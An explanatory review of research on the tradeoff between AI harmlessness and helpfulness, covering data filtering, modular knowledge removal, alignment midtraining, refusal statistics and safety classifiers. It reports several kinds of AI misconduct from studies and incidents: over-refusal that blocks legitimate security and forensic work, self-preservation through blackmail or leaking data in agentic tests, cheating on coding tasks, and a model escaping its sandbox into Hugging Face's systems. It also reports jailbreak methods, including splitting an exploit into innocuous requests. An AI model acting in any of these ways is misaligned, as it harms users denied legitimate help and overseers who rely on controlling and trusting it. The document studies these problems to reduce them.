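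The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles to filtering. Computing costs may be the smallest of these, because O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. Errors are harder to control. In Anthropic's experiments, the classifier that did best on artificial test documents didn't help in practice. When the researchers added it as a second check, the model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained without any filter.

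Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a news story about farming mentions a disease in one sentence, their method hides the medical words and keeps the rest. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this method damaged biology knowledge less than deleting documents did. In the largest models, token removal reduced medical knowledge to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document removal. The token-filtered models still scored slightly lower on biology questions, but their scores in more distant subjects stayed about the same.

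The researchers also trained the filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many health questions as an unfiltered model, but didn't refuse notably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Filtering can therefore make over-refusal worse if a developer adds refusal training afterwards, depending on whether the filter removes tokens or whole documents.

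Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learned to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. That is enough for the model to decline all questions about a subject. But the filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text, so it might be hard to train them to decline only the dangerous questions within a subject.

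### When toxic text makes a model safer

Removing harmful text can also make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. To measure harmlessness, they used an automatic scorer that rated the toxicity of the text each model generated from 0 to 100.

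Without steering, training on more 4chan data generally made the models more toxic. The researchers then steered the models by shifting their internal activations away from toxicity as the models generated text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data. Prediction error on ordinary web text measures how much steering damaged general ability. Lower is better in every column.

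| Training data and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

With weak steering, the model trained on toxic data did better on all three measures than the clean model did with medium steering, so the toxic data improved the tradeoff. The gain was large on ToxiGen and small on the other set of prompts. Comparing the two models at the same steering strength would be misleading, because at the higher settings steering damaged the model trained on toxic data more than the clean model.

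The benefit extended beyond steering. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the model with 10% toxic data scored 27.5, with almost the same prediction error. Fine-tuning on example answers narrowed the difference to less than two points. In a jailbreak test with strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the model with toxic data, a gap of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

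Li and colleagues explain the result by the same crowding that appears in Young's theory, which makes the directions for different concepts overlap. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap (cosine similarity) of 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informal speech. An overlap of 0.2 would reduce that to 2 units. In a very small artificial model, they found that a rare concept overlapped less with others as they added more examples of it. In Olmo, training with 4chan posts made toxic text slightly easier to recognise from the model's internal activity.

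This fits Maini and colleagues' finding that attacks succeeded more often when they trained on only the safest text. Before post-training and with ordinary sampling, the model that Sam and colleagues trained on only the safest text was likewise the least safe of the four.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these findings seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance* because the two kinds of study removed different things. Toxicity is a tendency that doesn't depend on precise facts. A model can learn abusive words from ordinary text, so deleting abusive posts may leave it able to insult people but worse at recognising an insult. The details of a virus come from relatively few documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily work out the details. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers present it as speculation, and these studies didn't test both kinds of removal in the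 same models. If it is right, developers should filter out technical knowledge about weapons but keep some examples of toxic language.

### Knowledge that developers can switch off

A filtered model has the same gaps for every user, including a vetted virologist. A developer could train a second model on unfiltered data for trusted users, but would have to pay for another full training run. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine biology knowledge to a removable part of a model. In tests on Wikipedia, this method balanced removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge better than either of two filters, including a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine and chemistry.

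The research company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, developed the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general parameters and its virology modules to predict the next token. Training updates the modules on every batch of this text but updates the general parameters on only some batches, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the modules. Deleting the modules then removes much of that knowledge.

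The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of its subject about as effectively as filtering the data would have, with little effect on general performance. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run produces $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model.

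GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. The researchers scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on a subject equally accurately. A lower score is better for subjects that a model is supposed to lack. With labels on only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. An unlabelled virology paper gets past a filter and trains the whole model. The researchers think that in GRAM, most of what is learned from such a paper goes into the virology module.

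A score of 0.60 still means the model predicts the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. Much of that ability may be general knowledge of language, and the researchers didn't test whether the model could help with a real task. The gap between models with and without virology widened as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The test of resistance to fine-tuning was also mild, using about 0.5 million tokens compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

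Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory whose assistant has knowledge of advanced virology that other users' assistants lack. The researcher with the bird flu question could then get a full answer, while an attacker who sent the same words would reach a model without that knowledge. Unlike filtering, the method lets a developer correct a mistake by switching a module back on.

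Modular pretraining therefore lets the developer give different users different answers, but the developer must decide who gets access. That requires the situational awareness that Mattsson and colleagues' theorem rules out, so the developer has to get it by checking users. A student with a legitimate interest but no institution to vouch for her would still lose the knowledge, while a malicious employee of an approved laboratory would have it. The modules also cover whole subjects, so a doctor without access to virology might lose harmless facts about vaccines along with the dangerous material. Smaller modules could reduce this loss, but Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate heavily overlapping capabilities.

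Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. The researchers don't know whether post-training would strengthen or erode the separation.

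## Training on values and reasons before the chat stage

Filtering limits what a model knows, but developers can also add text before chat training that teaches the model how an AI should behave and why. In studies of this approach, harmlessness mostly means the model's own good conduct, such as not deceiving its developers or blackmailing an employee, and rarely means refusing dangerous requests. A model can stop blackmailing people without refusing any user requests, so these results are only indirect evidence about the tradeoff. The studies didn't test the more direct question of whether a model that has learned why some requests are dangerous needs fewer refusals in post-training.

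### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text about AI includes a lot of science fiction about hostile machines and a growing number of research papers about deceptive ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns from such text to expect bad behaviour from AI systems, and then behaves badly itself when told it is an AI.

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, including midtraining, and varied the text about AI. For one model, they added synthetic news articles, research papers and stories that made up about 1% of the data. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes decision and takes the aligned action, and the text explains why it avoided the alternative.

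The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents for each, and left out the other 1,503.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
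|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than deleting bad ones. Maini and colleagues found something similar when they rewrote harmful web pages instead of deleting them.

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. When the system prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

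That gap is weaker evidence for early training than it looks. The safety data in post-training covered harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by an AI, so late training had little chance to close the gap. And two public Olmo chat models of about the same size, trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action only 8% and 13% of the time with the same prompt.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents appeared. The last two columns of the table are for models after post-training.

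| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices, base model | No system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Only in midtraining, the last 9% | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Only in a short extra run at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

With the system prompt, documents in midtraining alone gave about four-fifths of the full improvement, and documents in the short final run gave all of it, with less than a tenth as much synthetic text. A model therefore doesn't seem to need these documents from the beginning of training, so developers can add them to a base model they already have. The results give little support to the idea that values must come early to take hold.

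Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training and to 47% when they appeared late. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, and precise instruction-following hardly changed. But the model that saw the documents throughout lost 11 points on a science test and 11 on everyday physical reasoning, and the other two models each lost 6 points on general knowledge. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of this is chance.

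### A larger model and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misbehaving AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar tasks, with no safety training. Their scores on graduate-level science and competitive programming didn't differ significantly.

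On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but closer together. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In chat tests, including real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to provoke deception, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs usually did about as well as the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. Both did at least as well as the third model. The model that had read about misbehaving AIs did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AIs on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, but worse on a blackmail test. In tests of agents, such as coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the three models' averages didn't differ significantly.

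OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily in later training. If so, the models weren't copying the AIs they had read about. OpenAI also thinks 340 million tokens may have been too few, and it tried only one kind of document.

The drop from 45% to 9% is therefore strong evidence about how a model answers questions that resemble its training documents, but much weaker evidence about how it will behave when working as an agent.

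### The reason behind a behaviour

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one motive. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed tastes such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these tastes to a belief in affordable goods, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for America. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

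Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. An assistant that declines to explain how to build a bomb might have learned to avoid helping with violence, or to avoid the whole subject of explosives. Training documents that explain the reason for refusing could in principle help it refuse the bomb request and still answer a question about fireworks safety. This is the most promising link between values training and over-refusal, but it is still a conjecture.

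The effect is also less reliable than the cheese example suggests. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment as closely as possible with six models and both sets of documents. It tested whether the documents and the cheese conversations together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and not significant in five. In several models, the documents about America changed political opinions more when no cheese conversations followed.

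Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. It can protect itself by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a specification explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary one-question conversations that followed it.

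| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen 2.5 32B | Harmful actions, Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

With enough fine-tuning data, however, conversations alone brought Qwen 3 close to zero. For that model, the documents reduced the number of conversations needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on whether the conversations included reasoning, but they didn't achieve anything that late training couldn't. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of timing. One of the starting models in the replication by Baines and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been through chat training, so it was trained on the documents before the new conversations but after its first chat stage.

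### Do reasons work better than rules?

Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added detailed subrules of the same total length as the reasons. Both additions made the models behave better, but reasons were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. In Qwen 2.5, reasons cut the rate of this failure from 20% to 2%, while subrules cut it to 12%. In Qwen 3, reasons cut it from 6% to 0%, and subrules cut it to 2%.

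Anthropic found a larger advantage from training on reasons in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company responded when Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed or sabotaged people in fictional tests. In one test, an agent learns from company emails that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the agent wiped. A model without the corrective training might reason that blackmail is an "ethical gray area" but that it has to keep serving its goal.

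The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude faced similar situations and did not misbehave. This reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethical obligations openly, and removed those instructions before training. Claude's behaviour in these transcripts was the same, but training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

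In a third dataset, which contained no such situations, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gives advice in line with its constitution, Anthropic's document describing Claude's intended character. This dataset produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens, compared with about 30 million for each of the others. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit, so it is less likely to have learned only to pass one kind of test. The result depended heavily on how carefully the researchers prepared the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

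These results, which come from fine-tuning on chats, are good evidence for teaching reasons. They therefore support the content version of the artifact claim without relying on earlier training, at least if what matters is the model's own conduct.

To test earlier training separately, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. With a large, well-made set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories didn't mention blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

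Tice and colleagues had gotten poor results from training on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. They suspected that too much of the text was plot and scenery, or that a small model couldn't apply lessons from a novel to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's stories described the AI's reasons and inner state, which may have helped, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features matter.

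The two companies also got different results on whether such effects last. In Anthropic's experiments on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but the benefit OpenAI found mostly disappeared. The tasks used in the later training may explain the difference. Anthropic used environments that target harmlessness and so reward the behaviour the documents describe, while OpenAI used maths and coding tasks, which don't reward that behaviour.

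### How later training wears values away

Baines and colleagues measured how much contrary data it takes to override values from midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same crew.

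When the two motives later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A control model that had read unrelated text did so 37% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the control model 5%.

In conversation, however, the model with the 164 contrary examples could still describe the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

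Contrary examples also weakened the protection against self-preservation in Li and colleagues' experiment, though less completely. When 2% of the fine-tuning conversations went against the specification, Qwen 2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. When 20% were contrary, the model with the documents reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

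These experiments used contrary data deliberately, but ordinary training can erode values too, as two studies of compassion for animals found. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked being a good AI assistant with concern for animals. Their benchmark, ANIMA, contains requests for help with situations such as farming and wildlife management, and it measures how well the answers take animals into account. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores poorly.

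The document-trained model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the document-trained model learned from about 27 times as many tokens, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two formats. Its advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instructions.

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, asked whether the type of later data matters. They took a model already trained on the compassion documents and trained copies of it on either general instructions or coding problems. The table gives scores on 30 English questions from ANIMA.

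| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 general instructions | 36% |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 coding problems | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 general prompts | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 coding problems | 30% |

Fine-tuning on general instructions did more damage than fine-tuning on code with both training methods. The difference also appeared when questions were asked in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data was in English. Cao and colleagues similarly found that general instructions weakened refusals far more often than maths problems did. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with values because both use the same parts of the model, while code uses others.

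The title claims more than the experiment can support. Reinforcement learning on code also halved the compassion score, so helpfulness data isn't the only kind that lowers it. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, which might explain part of the gap between them. The general instructions came from Dolly, a dataset with known errors, and after training on it the model's score on ANIMA's control questions fell from 56% to 22%. The researchers acknowledge that this may reflect a broad loss of ability, which would also worsen the model's answers about animals even if helpfulness and compassion didn't conflict.

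Their finding on general moral reasoning is even less reliable. The coding-trained model led by 25.5 points in one run on 67 English questions. In another run, which also included Hindi and Malay, it led by only 2.8 points on the English questions and scored about a point lower than the other model overall.

Plaut's agents, by contrast, kept most of their safety gains through later helpfulness training. Plaut had taught safety with preference data from the same kind of task, so the result doesn't show that a general value learned from documents would last as well.

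### The missing measurements of helpfulness

Most of these studies checked whether values training made models less capable. Only one reported a test of over-refusal.

| Study | Effect on ability or helpfulness | Effect on over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 2 to 4 points lower on average | Not reported |
| OpenAI | No significant change in science or programming | Not reported |
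| Li and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly no change in user preference or coding | Not reported |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | No loss on standard ability tests | Not reported |
| Seawell and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported |
| Baines and colleagues | General knowledge about the same, instruction-following slightly lower | Somewhat higher |

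The best evidence on helpfulness comes from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team adapted Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a list of good traits, trained the model on documents describing a Gemini that has them, and then fine-tuned it on chats that demonstrate them. It tested the model in four situations unlike the training data, such as playing a therapist to a client with delusions. The chats improved behaviour in all four, and the documents improved it in most, often adding to the effect of the chats. The model and a version without this training did about equally well in side-by-side comparisons of their answers and on a coding test.

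The team spent many unsuccessful weeks before midtraining worked, and its early attempts often caused severe losses of ability. Starting from a model that hadn't yet had chat training seemed to help, because there were no chat skills for the documents to erase. Mixing ordinary chat data into fine-tuning also helped.

One early failure closely resembles over-refusal. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples of it doing so. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team's explanation is that if the data almost always shows a trait in action, the model learns to show it even where it doesn't fit. Kim and Kim's models picked up a stock refusal similarly. Replacing refusals with values therefore doesn't remove the risk of overreaction. The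 team suspects that a description of good traits should also explain when not to apply them.

A model can have values without being preachy or evasive, though. Seawell and colleagues' model kept its compassion score after coding training, yet it gave a meat sandwich recipe without moral comment. When a farmer asked about culling wild horses, it said culling might be the most effective option and added humane alternatives. These examples were selected, but they show that a model can weigh an animal's interests and still answer the question.

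However, in the only test of over-refusal, Baines and colleagues found that their midtrained versions of GLM-4.5-Air refused somewhat more of XSTest's safe prompts than a version without midtraining, while refusals of unsafe prompts stayed about the same. The midtraining documents were about assigning crews to ships, so the increase can't come from lessons about dangerous requests. It may be a side effect of the extra training. A direct test would be to teach one model why it should withhold bomb-making instructions but explain how to kill a Python process, teach another only to refuse, and compare their results on XSTest.

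## What deployed models show

Commercial models are much larger than the models in most of these experiments, and their refusals are harder to interpret. A refusal may come from the model's training, the system prompt or a separate classifier that screens messages, so a refusal alone doesn't show what the model learned.

### What the models refuse on their own

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports tests of both sides of the tradeoff with the classifiers switched off. The tests use harmful requests that clearly break Anthropic's usage policy and harmless ones that raise sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. Both sets cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. A reply to a harmful request passes if it doesn't help with the harm, so a safe redirection passes as well as a refusal. Anthropic tested each model both without a system prompt,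 as a developer might use it, and with the system prompt of Claude.ai, its consumer chat service.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0.59% | 99.2% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 0.09% | 98.5% | 0.47% |
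| Fable 5 | 96.9% | 0.01% | 99.5% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 0% | 99.5% | 0.34% |

All four models do well on both harmlessness and helpfulness. If every safe reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal, discrimination ($d'$) on Claude.ai ranges from about 4.6 for Sonnet 5 to 5.3 for Fable 5.1. The highest value Gupta and Tanwisuth found among their 13 models was 4.08, but they used different requests.

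A small tradeoff remains. The Claude.ai system prompt made every model both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the prompt prevented about nine-tenths of the harmful replies and added roughly one refusal per 300 harmless requests, a tradeoff most developers would probably accept.

On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 was as safe as Fable 5, released three months earlier, and refused fewer harmless requests, so the frontier between harmlessness and helpfulness moved outward. With no system prompt, it gave more harmful replies than Fable 5, whose over-refusal rate was already close to zero. Its safety shortfall against Opus 5 came mostly from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded such replies strictly, and many that it marked as failures discouraged drug use. An outreach worker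 might call the same replies helpful, so part of the apparent loss of safety depends on the grading.

The requests in these two sets are mostly easy to tell apart. A test of coding agents comes closer to the difficult cases, with 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 harmless or dual-use ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and completed 99.7% of the others, while Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% and completed 96.9%. The difference between these two models is consistent with a tradeoff. However, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, was as safe as Sonnet 5 and more useful, refusing 90.7% and completing 99.0%. Sonnet 5 seems to have given up some helpfulness for harmlessness compared with Sonnet 4.6, since Anthropic found that it refused malicious coding requests much more reliably but also over-refused more.

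Results on single requests also overstate the models' reliability in long conversations. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm (±14 points). The Claude.ai system prompt raised this to 94%.

### An independent index

Anthropic chose its own requests and graders. On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that runs the same tests on models from many developers. The index combines five evaluations (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four adapt public tests, including OR-Bench, and the firm built the fifth to check whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. Each model receives harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm.

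The score is a mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on the first. The weighting can determine which model scores higher. The table shows invented results, scored on the assumption that the mean is arithmetic and the first share counts double.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Equal weights | Refusals count double |
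|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 80% | 89 | 92 |
| Permissive | 86% | 98% | 92 | 90 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 67 |

The cautious model ranks higher only because of the weighting, so a buyer who loses money whenever an assistant turns away a customer should compare the models on each of the two rates separately.

Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight because of the harms it chose to cover. The first version covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The firm included only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideology, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context.

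These exclusions make the index a fair test of whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because they remove many of the requests for which no single reply is right for every sender. A model that scores well on both sides shows that safety needn't reduce usefulness much when the request itself reveals the harm, but its scores don't show how it would respond to the fireworks technician.

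Artificial Analysis also plots safety against general intelligence. Any link between the two needs careful interpretation, because the firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, including any filters, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This setup realistically reflects what a determined attacker would face. However, the most capable models tend to be proprietary, so they could look safer than open ones even if capability had no effect on how safely a model behaves without filters.

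Published figures for OpenAI and Google mostly concern resistance to attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak earlier models reliably. The safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. OpenAI's models did better than Google's in both comparisons, but the tests differ too much to show how far either company has improved. Resistance to attack alone also doesn't show whether that resistance came with over-refusal.

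### Classifiers that screen the traffic

Fable's own over-refusal rate is close to zero, but many of its users have run into blocks from classifiers outside the model. For cybersecurity, a probe monitors Claude's internal activations during every exchange and flags anything that seems related to hacking. A separate language model then checks the flagged traffic, and its output and the probe's together determine whether to block it. This design, based on Anthropic's earlier constitutional classifiers, saves computing because the second model only processes flagged traffic.

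When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. The classifiers consistently blocked requests in the company's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

Anthropic made the filters cautious on purpose. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 launched in June, acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, on average in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. The new filters block much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

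Some of that improvement came from a rule about what to block. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled programs, the finished files that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't, so the kind of code someone submits is a clue to their purpose. The rule helps most defenders but blocks analysts who have only a compiled program to examine.

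Even when the average is 5%, the rate can also be much higher for some users. Suppose 3% of sessions concern security or biology, and the classifiers flag 90% of those and 2% of all others. The overall rate is then about 4.6%, but an analyst who works only on security would have 90% of sessions flagged. Outside tests of Fable 5 found a similar contrast. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests by the firm Vals AI, the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, it refused about 35%, and the filters flagged some science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

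These rates can change suddenly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested the filters on harmless exam questions, warns that Anthropic can retune the filters on its servers without changing the model. A new model that seems to over-refuse less may therefore have the same training as the previous one and a looser filter.

Tighter filters would be harder to justify if they stopped only unskilled attackers. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known exploits and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, however, the testers obtained useful pieces by splitting the task into requests that looked defensive or educational. In four of these, they produced an exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Glukhov and colleagues described this kind of leak. Anthropic could block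 requests for the pieces too, but that would also block defenders who need them.

### One model with two levels of access

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different filters. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By the release of version 5.2 in November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

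How much a model can do for a person depends heavily on which version they can get. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 98% of trials, compared with 52% for Opus 5. A vetted defender can use that skill to find out which flaws are urgent. Verifying users gives the developer situational awareness, which Mattsson and colleagues' theorem assumes is absent, and it seems more reliable than asking the model to judge whether a user is authorised. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't check.

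Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, comparing them also comes close to a controlled experiment on how much the filters reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic, in a footnote, attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

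The score understates how often the filters were triggered, because Opus 4.8 can still solve many of the tasks redirected to it. If Mythos solved 90% of the affected tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 50%, a gap of 5.1 points would mean about 13% of all tasks had gone to Opus 4.8. Vals AI addressed this by publishing two scores for Fable 5, one that included the replacement answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

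None of this loss of helpfulness comes from training the model to be harmless. A developer could remove it by improving the filters or by checking who the user is, without retraining anything.

### Complaints about blocked work

Security teams have complained most about refusals. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's Talos security group, describes analysts who need a model to untangle disguised malware or explain a working exploit. When the model refuses, they must do the work by hand, perhaps during an attack.

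Bianco's main case comes from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model, being tested with its guardrails removed, escaped its sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused the forensic request. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, and the switch delayed its response. Hugging Face could switch because its business is running open models, and most companies would not have had that option.

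Bianco argues that guardrails slow down only defenders, because attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. That depends on how good the unrestricted models are, and Bianco thinks they have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, refusing hackers achieves little, but defenders can also switch models, as Hugging Face did, and are mainly hindered by the delay and the work of keeping a second model ready. If the gap is still wide, guardrails deny attackers something valuable, but blocked defenders lose more too. The Hugging Face incident shows that guardrails can hinder defenders, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

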